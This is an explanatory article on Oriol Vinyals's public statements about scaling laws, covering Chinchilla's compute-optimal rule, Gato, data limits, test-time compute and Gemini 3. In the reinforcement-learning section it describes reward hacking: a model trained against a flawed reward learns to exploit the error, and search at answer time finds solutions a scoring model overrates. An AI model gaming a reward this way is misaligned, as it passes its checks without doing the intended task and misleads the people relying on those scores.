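# Oriol Vinyals on scaling laws and their limits

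## Scaling laws and what Vinyals said of them before Gemini

Oriol Vinyals is a Spanish machine-learning researcher who spent 13 years at Google, where he co-led AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, and later Gemini, the company's main family of AI models. He left in August 2026 to co-found a startup called Discovery Loop, according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (2026). He also co-wrote the 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, which revised the rules for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. The paper left open how far more data, bigger models and more computing can advance AI, and where it will need new ideas. Much of what he has said in public since 2021 bears on that question.

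A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters (Vinyals usually calls them "weights"). The number of parameters is the model's size. To train the model, engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the true next token more probable. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

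Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. In the work below, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, and a common approximation is six operations per parameter per token. Doubling the parameters therefore takes about as much compute as doubling the data, so researchers with a fixed amount of compute have to choose between a larger model and more data.

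The scaling laws in this section are about pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. In post-training, which comes next, engineers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and an algorithm adjusts it according to a reward, such as a point for a won game or a correct solution.

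### The Chinchilla study

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, data and compute. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published influential ones in 2020. They found that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and advised using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more data. Other researchers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both learned from about 300 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model reached 530 billion parameters with slightly less data.

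In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), including Vinyals, returned to the question with over 400 training runs. They trained models of 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate how best to split a compute budget between model size and training data. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found the run with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones ran out of budget before they had seen enough text. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

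All three indicated that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should increase a bit more than threefold.

Kaplan's group had reached such a different result partly because of its training schedule. Engineers make smaller parameter adjustments as a run goes on, following a schedule, and a model does best when the schedule ends at about the same time as the data. Kaplan's group had used one schedule length for every model. A loss measured partway through was therefore worse than the same model would have reached on a schedule that ended there, which distorted the comparison between long and short runs. Many of the group's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

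The new rule implied that Gopher was about four times too big for the compute used to train it. So DeepMind used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a broad collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla was also better at predicting text, but Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on that result because its training data was over four times larger and so more likely to include some of the test passages.

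Later models have long since passed these 2022 records. The results were a persuasive but rather limited test of the rule, because DeepMind had only two comparable runs at full scale, with nothing in between. DeepMind also noticed a slight bend in its curves at high compute, which suggested that even its own advice might overstate the best model size.

The rule has since become a rough guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use will often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run for each question.

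### What more parameters can buy when the data runs short

The formula from the third method is short:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain what word comes next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers find by fitting the formula to real training runs. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two extra losses shrink as the model and the amount of data grow.

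The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the paper's charts by reading the position and colour of each dot, then fitted the formula again. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the paper's other two methods and the 20 that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. Its error margins were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original lead authors then confirmed the cause: the fitting program had averaged its errors instead of summing them, so it stopped too early. Rounding in the printed constants made the problem worse. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so the paper's main advice still holds.

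The corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) let anyone calculate how much a larger model would reduce the loss. Because of rounding, some rows in the table add up to 0.001 more or less than the loss shown.

| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from finite size | Extra loss from finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
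| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters, same data | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | no limit | 1.4 trillion | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| Ten times the compute, split evenly | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| Ten times the parameters and ten times the data | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

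The first row shows that Gopher's shortage of data adds more than twice as much to its loss as its limited size does. For Chinchilla, the two contributions are nearly equal. Giving Chinchilla ten times the parameters and no new text lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.929. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same data would have a loss of 1.892, because the data term would not change. A 700-billion-parameter model trained on ten times the text would do slightly better than that. With only ten times the compute, a builder would do better to split the increase evenly between size and data than to use it all on size.

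The third decimal deserves little trust. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.03 for E alone, and the largest models behind the fit had around 16 billion parameters, so every row of the table is an extrapolation. The form of the formula is also open to argument, because it adds the two shortfalls as if they were independent. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which size and data interact. On one collection of training runs, this version cut the error in predicting larger models by about two-thirds, but at the furthest extrapolations it was hardly better than Chinchilla's.

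None of this solves a shortage of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. They concluded that further scaling would depend on large, high-quality datasets. Vinyals returned to this concern in December 2024. Their training runs also never repeated data, so the formula could not show how far repeated text might substitute for new text.

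### Gato and the dispute of May 2022

Vinyals discussed scale publicly before the Chinchilla paper came out. In December 2021, as head of DeepMind's deep learning team, he was the guest on TWIML AI's *Deep Learning, Transformers, and the Consequences of Scale with Oriol Vinyals* (2021). The show notes list two topics he returned to for years. One was whether transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, would move the field beyond its state at the time or whether another design would serve better. The other was the consequences of the scale the field had already reached.

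DeepMind then released Gato in May 2022, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. Two months later, in *Oriol Vinyals*, episode 306 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vinyals explained that Gato works by turning everything into a sequence of whole numbers. For example, the numbers up to 10,000 might stand for pieces of text, the next block for small patches of an image, and the highest block for actions, such as "up" in an Atari game or a force on a robot's joint. Like a language model, Gato predicts the next number, which might stand for a word or a move. It was trained on web text and on recordings of other DeepMind agents, each a specialist at one game or task, which it learned to imitate.

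It was generally not as good as its teachers. It was also small, at about a billion parameters, so the obvious question was how a larger version would perform.

Within days of Gato's release, Nando de Freitas, who led research at DeepMind and co-wrote the Gato paper, wrote on Twitter, "The Game is Over!" and said it was all about scale now. But the work he listed as remaining included safety, efficiency, better memory, more kinds of input and innovative data, as well as size. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, responded to the debate in a post saying that scaling up was necessary but not sufficient. He wrote that some fundamental concepts were still missing, and that since nobody knew how many, nobody could predict how long human-level AI would take.

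They disagreed partly about what the word "scaling" covered. De Freitas counted better memory as one of the challenges of scaling, but a critic could just as well call it a missing concept. They mainly disagreed about whether the remaining problems were of a known kind, which good engineers with enough computers would solve, or whether some of them needed a new idea.

Vinyals had also tweeted, "Gato is not the end, it's the beginning," followed by "Meow" and a cat emoji. When Fridman asked about the tweet, he gave two reasons for calling Gato a beginning. The first was that a larger Gato might start to connect what it had read on the internet with what it did in a game, so that each kind of data helped with the other. His team had hoped for this, but he said "that moment we didn't quite see." He also thought that the data needed different preparation. Gato got an Atari screen with no explanation,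 whereas a person would first be told that it was a game and what the goal was. He said better results would come "not only through scale, but also through some new research."

The hope about size was a guess, with much less evidence for it than for the forecasts about text. Hoffmann and colleagues had measured the trade-off between model size and amount of data only for language, though they wrote that they expected a similar one for other kinds of data.

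### Throwing the weights away

Vinyals was more bothered by the waste of starting each new model from random parameters. Doing so discards the training that went into the last one, "which feels very sad," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. DeepMind could certainly train a bigger Gato from scratch, but he said that growing its existing billion parameters into a larger network was "extraordinarily hard."

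He did have a partial success to point to. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021), Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues left a trained language model unchanged and taught a separate vision network to turn pictures into input the language model could use. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues took this approach further in *Flamingo*, and Vinyals was an author of both papers. The Flamingo team froze Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and added about 10 billion more, some of them from a network that could already process images. The resulting model could hold a conversation about a photograph, and the team did not have to train Chinchilla again to build it.

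That gives an old model a new kind of input, which is different from making the model bigger. Vinyals acknowledged this when he said he didn't know whether DeepMind would build its next language model on Chinchilla or start again. Growing a model from old parameters may also save less than it seems to. If each generation takes ten times the compute of the last, the discarded training amounts to only about a tenth of the compute the new model needs. Reuse would matter far more to a lab that retrains at roughly the same size every few months, which was the habit Vinyals was complaining about.

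### Where the curves stop helping

Vinyals was proud of scaling laws but careful about them. He told Fridman that they let a lab study small models and then work out how much data a model ten times larger would need, instead of finding out by trial and error. But he said they were "very empirical laws," not like laws of physics. If the extrapolations hit a limit, labs would scale their models somewhat badly until somebody found better extrapolations.

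One limit of scaling laws was already apparent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which he co-wrote in 2022. It surveys tasks on which small models do no better than chance but larger ones suddenly do better. On simple tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, he saw performance improve smoothly with size. On problems that take several steps of thought, it could stay at chance up to some scale and then rise sharply. He suspected that the jump would look smoother if one could measure the steps separately.

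Simple arithmetic supports his point. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will solve about 0.1% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about 35%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore raise the score from almost zero to a respectable level. Vinyals said he had no theory of this. In practice, a researcher with a new design might have to build it at enormous size to tell whether it helped on hard problems.

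Fridman also asked him about "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Vinyals agreed with most of it. He wanted systems to learn from raw data with as little hand-tuning as possible. He thought scale was necessary but "possibly not sufficient," and that the field might need a couple of breakthroughs. His position was close to LeCun's, though more mildly worded, and he worked at the same company as de Freitas, who had just declared the game over.

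In his essay, Sutton names search, meaning trying out many possibilities, alongside learning as a method that keeps improving with more computation. Vinyals was "not so convinced about the search bit." Search works well in Go, where the rules settle who has won and a program can discard bad lines of play, but he found it hard to see how a program would discard bad options in many other tasks. He remained unconvinced even though he brought up a counterexample from his own lab, AlphaCode, which combined large models with a massive search over candidate programs and reached a human level in coding competitions.

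The gap he described at most length was the models' inability to keep learning from experience. A model of 2022 learned from a fixed set of data, and its parameters didn't change afterward, however much people talked to it. He estimated that it could retain about 2,000 words of the current conversation and lost whatever came before that. To teach a system StarCraft the way one teaches a friend, he said, you would need to show it videos, send it whole articles and answer its questions as it played, which was far more than the models of the time could take in. He hoped to see something like this within five to ten years, but said transformers might not be enough and another breakthrough might have to come first.

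Vinyals was also unsure where a breakthrough would come from, and did not assume it would come from the lab with the most computers. Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, came from a group in Montreal. By his account, he and his colleagues at Google had eight graphics processors, a lot at the time, and the Montreal group found the better idea partly because it had fewer.

Vinyals was confident that AI would reach human level in his lifetime, since a model that learns from what people write and do can plausibly come to match them. Surpassing people would take reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. In Go the reward is a win, but he was not sure that anybody could specify one for intelligence in general. He said it was "not so clear in my lifetime" whether AI would surpass human level across the board.

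## December 2024: limited data, and more computing at answer time

By the end of 2024 Vinyals was a vice president at Google DeepMind and co-led Gemini, a very expensive model. On 12 December, as Google was introducing Gemini 2.0, Google DeepMind's podcast released *Gemini 2.0 and the evolution of agentic AI with Oriol Vinyals* (2024), a 49-minute interview by the mathematician Hannah Fry. He told her that making models bigger was bringing diminishing returns and that training data was finite. The next day, at a conference in Vancouver, his former co-author Ilya Sutskever went further and predicted the end of pre-training as people knew it.

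The Decoder's *DeepMind Vice President sees AI on the brink of a fundamental shift* quotes several passages of the interview in English. Wallstreetcn's *Google Gemini head explains* (2024) gives a nearly complete text. That text was translated from English into Chinese and back, so it is a good guide to Vinyals's arguments but not to his exact words.

### Ten times the parameters for the same gain

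Fry asked whether the gains from scaling had levelled off. According to Wallstreetcn's text, Vinyals replied that bigger models kept improving on tasks with a clear measure, such as machine translation. But he warned against expecting as much progress in the next three years as in the last three, because each further improvement of the same size took about ten times as many parameters.

The Chinchilla formula predicts even smaller gains. With the corrected constants, going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.100, and going on to 700 billion lowers it by only another 0.045. The two statements can both be true, since loss and test scores are different measures and a small drop in loss can sometimes raise a score a lot.

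In The Decoder's report, Vinyals compared the problem to tidying a room, where the first ten minutes make a huge difference but another ten make none "once you're like 7 hours in." He thought factual accuracy was similar, because a model can be right most of the time and the last invented facts are still very hard to eliminate.

Fry suggested that computing power, at least, had no real limit. Vinyals disagreed. A large model runs on many chips that constantly exchange results, and the signals take time to travel, so beyond some size the chips work too inefficiently for the training run to be worthwhile.

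He did not conclude that progress would stall. Gemini had also improved because his team changed the architecture, the order of the training data, the length of training and the filtering of poor text. Because a full training run is expensive, he said, the team saves up such improvements and combines them in the next big run.

If each of five changes lets a team reach the same loss with 15% less compute, and the reductions multiply, together they cut the compute needed by more than half. In practice some of them will overlap, making the total reduction smaller. Google has not published the size or training compute of its larger Gemini models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of any improvement came from scale and how much from changes like these.

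### One internet

Vinyals agreed with Fry that the supply of data was limited. Labs were beginning to think they would run out of text for pre-training. Without enough data, he said, the returns from scaling get even worse.

Sutskever's talk centred on the shortage. He was a former chief scientist of OpenAI and had co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, earlier that year. He was speaking at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, because "Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks", a 2014 paper he wrote with Vinyals and Quoc Le, had won the conference's Test of Time award. The award goes to work from ten years earlier that has shaped the field. Belgrave, Fan and colleagues explained in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (2024) that the organisers made an exception that year and honoured two papers because both had been so influential.

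The 2014 network read a sentence and then translated it one word at a time, predicting each word from the original and the translation so far. According to a transcript of the talk, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*, Sutskever summed up the work as a large network that predicts the next token and learns from a large dataset. The team had claimed on its closing slide in 2014 that a large enough network and dataset would guarantee success. He called this arguably the start of the scaling hypothesis.

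Ten years later Sutskever told the audience that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," as Dastin reported in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (2024). He said that compute keeps growing as chips, algorithms and computing clusters improve, but data does not, "because we have but one internet." He compared data to a fossil fuel, created once and then used up, and said the field had reached peak data.

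This follows quite directly from the Chinchilla rule. If parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a thousandfold increase in compute calls for about 32 times as much data. A lab that has already used most of the good text on the web cannot find that much more. But the argument doesn't establish when data will run short, and Sutskever himself said the existing data would still take the field quite far. The limit also depends on what counts as data. The stock of written text grows slowly, but a lab that can learn from video, or from its own models' attempts at a problem, has far more data.

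Sutskever listed agents, synthetic data and more computing at answer time as things people were already trying. He also showed a chart of brain mass against body mass in mammals, on which early humans and their relatives follow a steeper line than other species. He saw this as a precedent for a different kind of scaling. The chart is encouraging but weak evidence, because it doesn't show what an AI lab should change. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes some of his theorizing as "incredibly simplistic and fanciful." By the time of that interview, Sutskever was calling 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and saying the field was going back to research.

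Sutskever thanked Vinyals and Le, who had been on stage just before the talk, but he gave it alone, so the prediction that pre-training will end is his, not Vinyals's. In the interview, Vinyals also considered data limited, but he did not conclude that pre-training will end. He leaned toward thinking that labs could push the limit back a little.

### Finding more to learn from

One of Vinyals's suggestions was synthetic data, such as the same knowledge rewritten in several ways. This might help because, in his view, existing training methods do not extract all the information on the internet. A model trained on one phrasing of a fact may fail to use it in another context, and more phrasings could fix that.

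Fry asked whether Gemini could write its own version of the internet and then train the next Gemini on it. Vinyals thought this was, at first glance, a bad idea, because a dataset contains a limited amount of information and rewriting it adds none.

It can also lose some. Suppose one web page in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it writes a thousand new pages, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the fact, and a successor trained only on those pages cannot learn it. Keeping the original pages in the training data prevents this loss, but then the new pages can only help the successor learn the old ones better.

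Chess is the best argument that synthetic data can do more than this. Its rules fit on a page, but a program can learn more from games it plays against itself than from any record of human games. The information was implicit in the rules, and computing made it explicit. This works because the rules also determine who won. Essays have no comparable test for whether a sentence is true, so a model that trains on its own essays may learn its own mistakes. Sutskever, too, called working out what synthetic data should mean "a big challenge."

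Vinyals was more hopeful about video. "There's a lot of it," he said in a passage that The Decoder quotes, and he thought a model could derive from it "a lot of laws of physics, a lot of how the world works." Labs had so far taken the shortcut of training mostly on images and clips with written descriptions. A model trained this way learns to connect a picture with its caption but may miss whatever the caption leaves out. Nobody had yet shown that a model could learn concepts such as physical laws from video alone, and Vinyals returned to that question in 2026.

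Training on video could disappoint in the same way as Gato, in which learning from games did little to improve its handling of text, and vice versa. A model might become very good at predicting how water splashes without getting better at answering questions about physics. Much of what changes between frames, such as the flicker of leaves, is also difficult to predict and of little use.

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage differently, because the model trains on its own attempts. Vinyals gave Fry the example of poetry. Pre-training teaches a model what poems on the internet are generally like, good and bad. To get only good ones, trainers could score each finished poem 1 or 0 and adjust the model's parameters accordingly. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because there is nothing to reinforce if every poem scores 0.

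Vinyals said this stage of training was still relatively short for language models because people disagree about how good a poem is, whereas a chess program can confirm a checkmate. Labs get around this problem by training a reward model, a second model that learns from people's preferences and then scores new answers. He guessed that a model judging its own output might do reasonably well 80% of the time.

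The errors matter more than that figure suggests, because training steers the model toward them. Vinyals asked Fry to imagine a chess reward that wrongly counts a pawn on some odd square as a win. The program would learn to put a pawn there, which would earn the reward but would not be good chess. Fry proposed using another model as the final judge, but Vinyals pointed out that it would need training too. Human experts would be the best source of judgments, but they cannot grade 10,000 answers every few seconds while the model trains. So reinforcement learning needs less human text, but for anything a program cannot check it needs human judgment, which is also scarce.

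### A CPU with a digital body

The Decoder reported that Vinyals described language models as a kind of "CPU", or central processing unit, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. A CPU isn't much use without storage, a screen or a network connection, and he saw text-only models in a similar way. The next step was to give the model a "digital body", meaning the ability to search the web, run code it has written and operate a browser.

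The model writes a request, such as a search query, as part of its output. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. With a search engine, it can look up yesterday's news, which is too recent to be in its training data.

He returned to his 2022 example of teaching a system StarCraft. He now imagined a model that would watch videos of the game, read the forums, download the game and practise its weak points, then email him a few weeks later to suggest a match. The short memory he had complained of in 2022 was less of an obstacle, because Gemini could by then take in millions of tokens at once, enough for a whole film. He counted this among the year's breakthroughs.

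Vinyals said "anything a human can do on a browser" was possible in principle, but many steps remained. He also said developers would have to run such models in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage from an unintended action. A digital body gives a model access to more information but does not by itself make the model better at using it. Vinyals saw longer thinking as a way to improve that.

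### Letting the model think for longer

Test-time compute is the calculation a model does while it answers. Writing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters does about 140 billion operations per token. If it answers a mathematics question in ten tokens, it does about 1.4 trillion operations, however hard the question is. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of working, it does about a thousand times as many. It can also read earlier results in its working and build on them.

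Vinyals gave the example of a news summary. A model could search for a hundred articles and summarise them all at once. Or it could summarise each article separately, group the summaries by topic, check any suspicious claims and only then write the version the user sees. The model would choose these steps itself, without a programmer laying them out in advance.

Vinyals told Fry that longer thinking was another axis of scaling, which Google was just starting to unlock, and that he hoped it would break some of the limits seen in pure pre-training. The introduction to Wallstreetcn's text links that hope to data, but in the interview he was talking about longer thinking. He gave few details, and the part on reasoning lasts about two and a half minutes by Google DeepMind's timecodes.

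Vinyals had doubts about search in 2022 because bad options are hard to discard, and longer thinking does not remove that difficulty. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and makes ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At least one attempt is therefore right about 89% of the time, but a person or a program still has to identify a correct one.

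| Way of choosing the answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% |
| Ten attempts, one picked at random | 20% |
| Ten attempts and a perfect checker | 89% |
| Ten attempts and a checker that judges each answer correctly 80% of the time | 49% |
| Ten attempts, most common answer, every mistake different | 65% |
| Ten attempts, most common answer, one particular mistake made 40% of the time | 20% |

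The fourth row uses Vinyals's guess of 80%. On average, two of the ten answers are right, and the checker accepts 1.6 of those and 1.6 of the eight wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right half the time, and more attempts cannot raise the chance of a right answer above 50%. Taking the most common answer needs no checker and works well if the wrong answers vary. But if the model tends to repeat one mistake, this method doesn't help, and with a hundred attempts the right answer would be the most common less than 1% of the time.

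Even the 89% depends on the attempts being independent. A model that scores 20% on a test may solve the same fifth of the problems every time, in which case repeating the test would not solve any more of them.

Test-time compute should therefore help most where checking answers is easy and reliable, as with computer code or formal proofs. According to The Decoder, Vinyals similarly expected AI to surpass people first in scientific fields with clear criteria for success. He gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of a "narrow but superintelligent system."

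### What the experiments found

In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley and Google DeepMind had published an early measurement of the gains from extra compute at answer time. They gave a language model competition mathematics problems and let it either revise its answers or search through many possible solutions, with a second model scoring the steps. When they matched the method to the difficulty of the problem, they needed about a quarter of the compute to get the same results as generating many full answers and keeping the best-scored one. On problems that the smaller model could already solve some of the time, giving it extra compute at answer time could produce better results than using a model 14 times larger, for the same total compute.

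On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped little, and compute was more useful in pre-training. On easy problems, heavy search sometimes made the results worse because it found solutions that the scoring model overrated. Vinyals described the same weakness in reward models, and here it appeared at answer time.

Searches found no 2025 interview in which Vinyals discussed the subject further. His colleague Jack Rae described Gemini's thinking stage that year, in AI Engineer's *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, as an adjustable loop of computation before the final answer, which also lets developers control how much they spend on a question.

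Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* gives 2025 results for the same models with and without thinking on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set written by experts in many fields.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no thinking | 64.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking | 66.7% | 6.9% |
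| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 78.3% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 82.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 86.4% | 21.6% |

Thinking removed about a fifth of Flash's errors on GPQA Diamond. This is a useful gain of 4.5 percentage points, though it amounts to only about nine of the test's 198 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, thinking added 2.6 points, while moving from Flash to the more expensive Pro added 10.6. Many of that exam's questions require obscure facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it never learned them. Comparing Flash with and without thinking may also understate the value of training a model to reason, because both modes use the same parameters and some of that training probably improves the quick answers too.

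Longer thinking also has diminishing returns. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* examines the charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. They show accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, whether the compute is used in training or while answering. Each equal step up in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Vinyals had described much the same problem with parameters. A lab pays for a training run once, but longer thinking adds to the cost of every question.

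## November 2025: the claim that pre-training has no walls in sight

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and Vinyals wrote on X the same day that the secret behind it was simply "Improving pre-training & post-training." He said that, contrary to the popular belief that scaling was over, the team had made "a drastic jump" in pre-training. The step from Gemini 2.5 to 3.0 was "as big as we've ever seen," he wrote, with "No walls in sight!" He called post-training "a total greenfield" with lots of room for better algorithms. Tim Kellogg's *Evidence that Gemini 3 is very large* reproduces the post.

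Vinyals added that he, Sutskever and Quoc Le had discussed the belief in "our NeurIPS '25 talk." The year must be a slip, because the 2025 conference did not open until December, two weeks after the post. According to Belgrave and colleagues, the three men won their award at the previous conference, which ran from 10 to 15 December 2024 (NeurIPS, 2024). So Vinyals was responding to the talk in which Sutskever had predicted that pre-training as people knew it would end.

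That same week in 2024, Vinyals had told Hannah Fry that each further gain took about ten times as many parameters. The new post is compatible with that statement, even if it sounds like a change of mind. A lab can face steeply diminishing returns and still see no wall, because on a curve like Chinchilla's the loss keeps falling toward a floor, more and more slowly, without suddenly stopping.

### What "scaling" meant

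Many readers took the post as proof that the scaling laws still held. They were running together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Did Vinyals make it? | Do Gemini 3's published results support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss still falls as the formula predicts | No, he did not mention loss | No, Google published no loss figures |
| Larger training runs still pay | He implied it by denying that scaling was over | They fit it, but Google did not say how large the run was |
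| Better methods improve pre-training at a given size | Partly: he credited improved pre-training but said nothing about size | Partly: Google credited changes to the architecture, but the size may have changed too |

The confusion is old. Beren, a machine-learning blogger, points out that clear scaling laws relate only the number of parameters, the amount of data from one fixed source, and loss on that same kind of data. People use "scaling" much more loosely, to include better data, more reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

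The difference matters when data quality changes. A model trained on random web pages has to learn a lot about forum slang and celebrity gossip before it learns much mathematics. If engineers replace some of those pages with good mathematical text, a model of the same size will solve more problems. The lab can't compare the new model's loss on the new mixture with the old model's loss on the old one, so it would have to test both models on the same text to know whether prediction had improved.

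### The scores

Google put the benchmark results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, a short document describing the model. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, transcribed them from a copy that briefly appeared online.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 86.4% | 91.9% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 88.0% | 95.0% |
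| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | 21.6% | 37.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 4.9% | 31.1% |
| MathArena Apex (very hard competition mathematics) | 0.5% | 23.4% |

These gains are large, but their size depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, wrong answers fell from about 27 to 16 out of 198, and the test left little room for a larger gain. On MathArena Apex, the older model had failed almost completely. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 1501 on LMArena, where people vote between two models' answers, against 1451 for 2.5 Pro, according to VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3 claiming the lead in math*. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes in a direct comparison.

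Vinyals said the step was as big as any before it, but not by what measure. If he meant a fall in pre-training loss, nobody outside Google could check the claim.

The scores also come from the finished model, after post-training and with thinking. Google had trained it by reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, which could account for much of the gain in mathematics. To isolate the effect of pre-training, Google would have had to publish results for both models before post-training.

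Longer thinking had added little to Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on Humanity's Last Exam, so a rise of 15.9 points on the test suggests that Gemini 3 Pro had more stored knowledge. Either better pre-training or a bigger model would explain that. Some of the rise might also come from test questions leaking into the training data. At a NeurIPS 2025 question session, the Gemini team said that public benchmarks stay useful for only a limited time because models may learn from them, according to an attendee's notes published by gdymind. The team also had internal benchmarks.

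### Guesses about the model's size

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives neither a parameter count nor the training compute. It describes Gemini 3 Pro as a new model rather than a modification of an earlier one, which suggests that the team again started from random parameters, the practice that had made Vinyals "very sad" in 2022. It also attributes part of the improvement to architectural changes. This is the best published evidence that methods mattered, although Google DeepMind did not say how much they mattered.

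The "size" of Gemini 3 Pro is ambiguous because it is a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Its parameters are divided into groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If a model has one trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on a token takes about as much compute as training an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. Its builders could add more experts, and so more parameters, without using much more compute.

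The investor Tunguz wrote, without giving a source, that Gemini 3 had one trillion parameters, the same number as Gemini 2.5. He nevertheless concluded that Gemini 3 "proves the scaling laws are intact." If his figure is right, the model is better evidence for improved methods than for the benefits of size. More training data might still have helped, but he gave no figures for that.

Kellogg argued that the new model was much larger. He cited a finding by the testing company Artificial Analysis that, among models with published parameters, larger ones tended to score higher on accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was very high, so he inferred that it was probably very large. He also recalled Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that a new major version number meant roughly a tenfold increase in scale. Kellogg passed on an estimate of 7.5 trillion parameters, but lowered it to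 about 5 trillion a day later because the original estimate assumed a number format that Google's chips might not support.

The correlation is reasonable evidence, but better training data would also raise accuracy. The estimate also dropped by a third overnight, which shows how little evidence it was based on.

Jensen and Sekhon (2025), of the investment firm Bridgewater, made a third guess in *Google's Gemini 3 Means AI's “Resource Grab” Phase Is On*. They called Gemini 3 a significantly bigger model and estimated that its pre-training had used at least two to three times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and possibly ten times. Their estimate does not show how pre-training compute changed from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, because Gemini 2.5 might already have used more than the OpenAI models.

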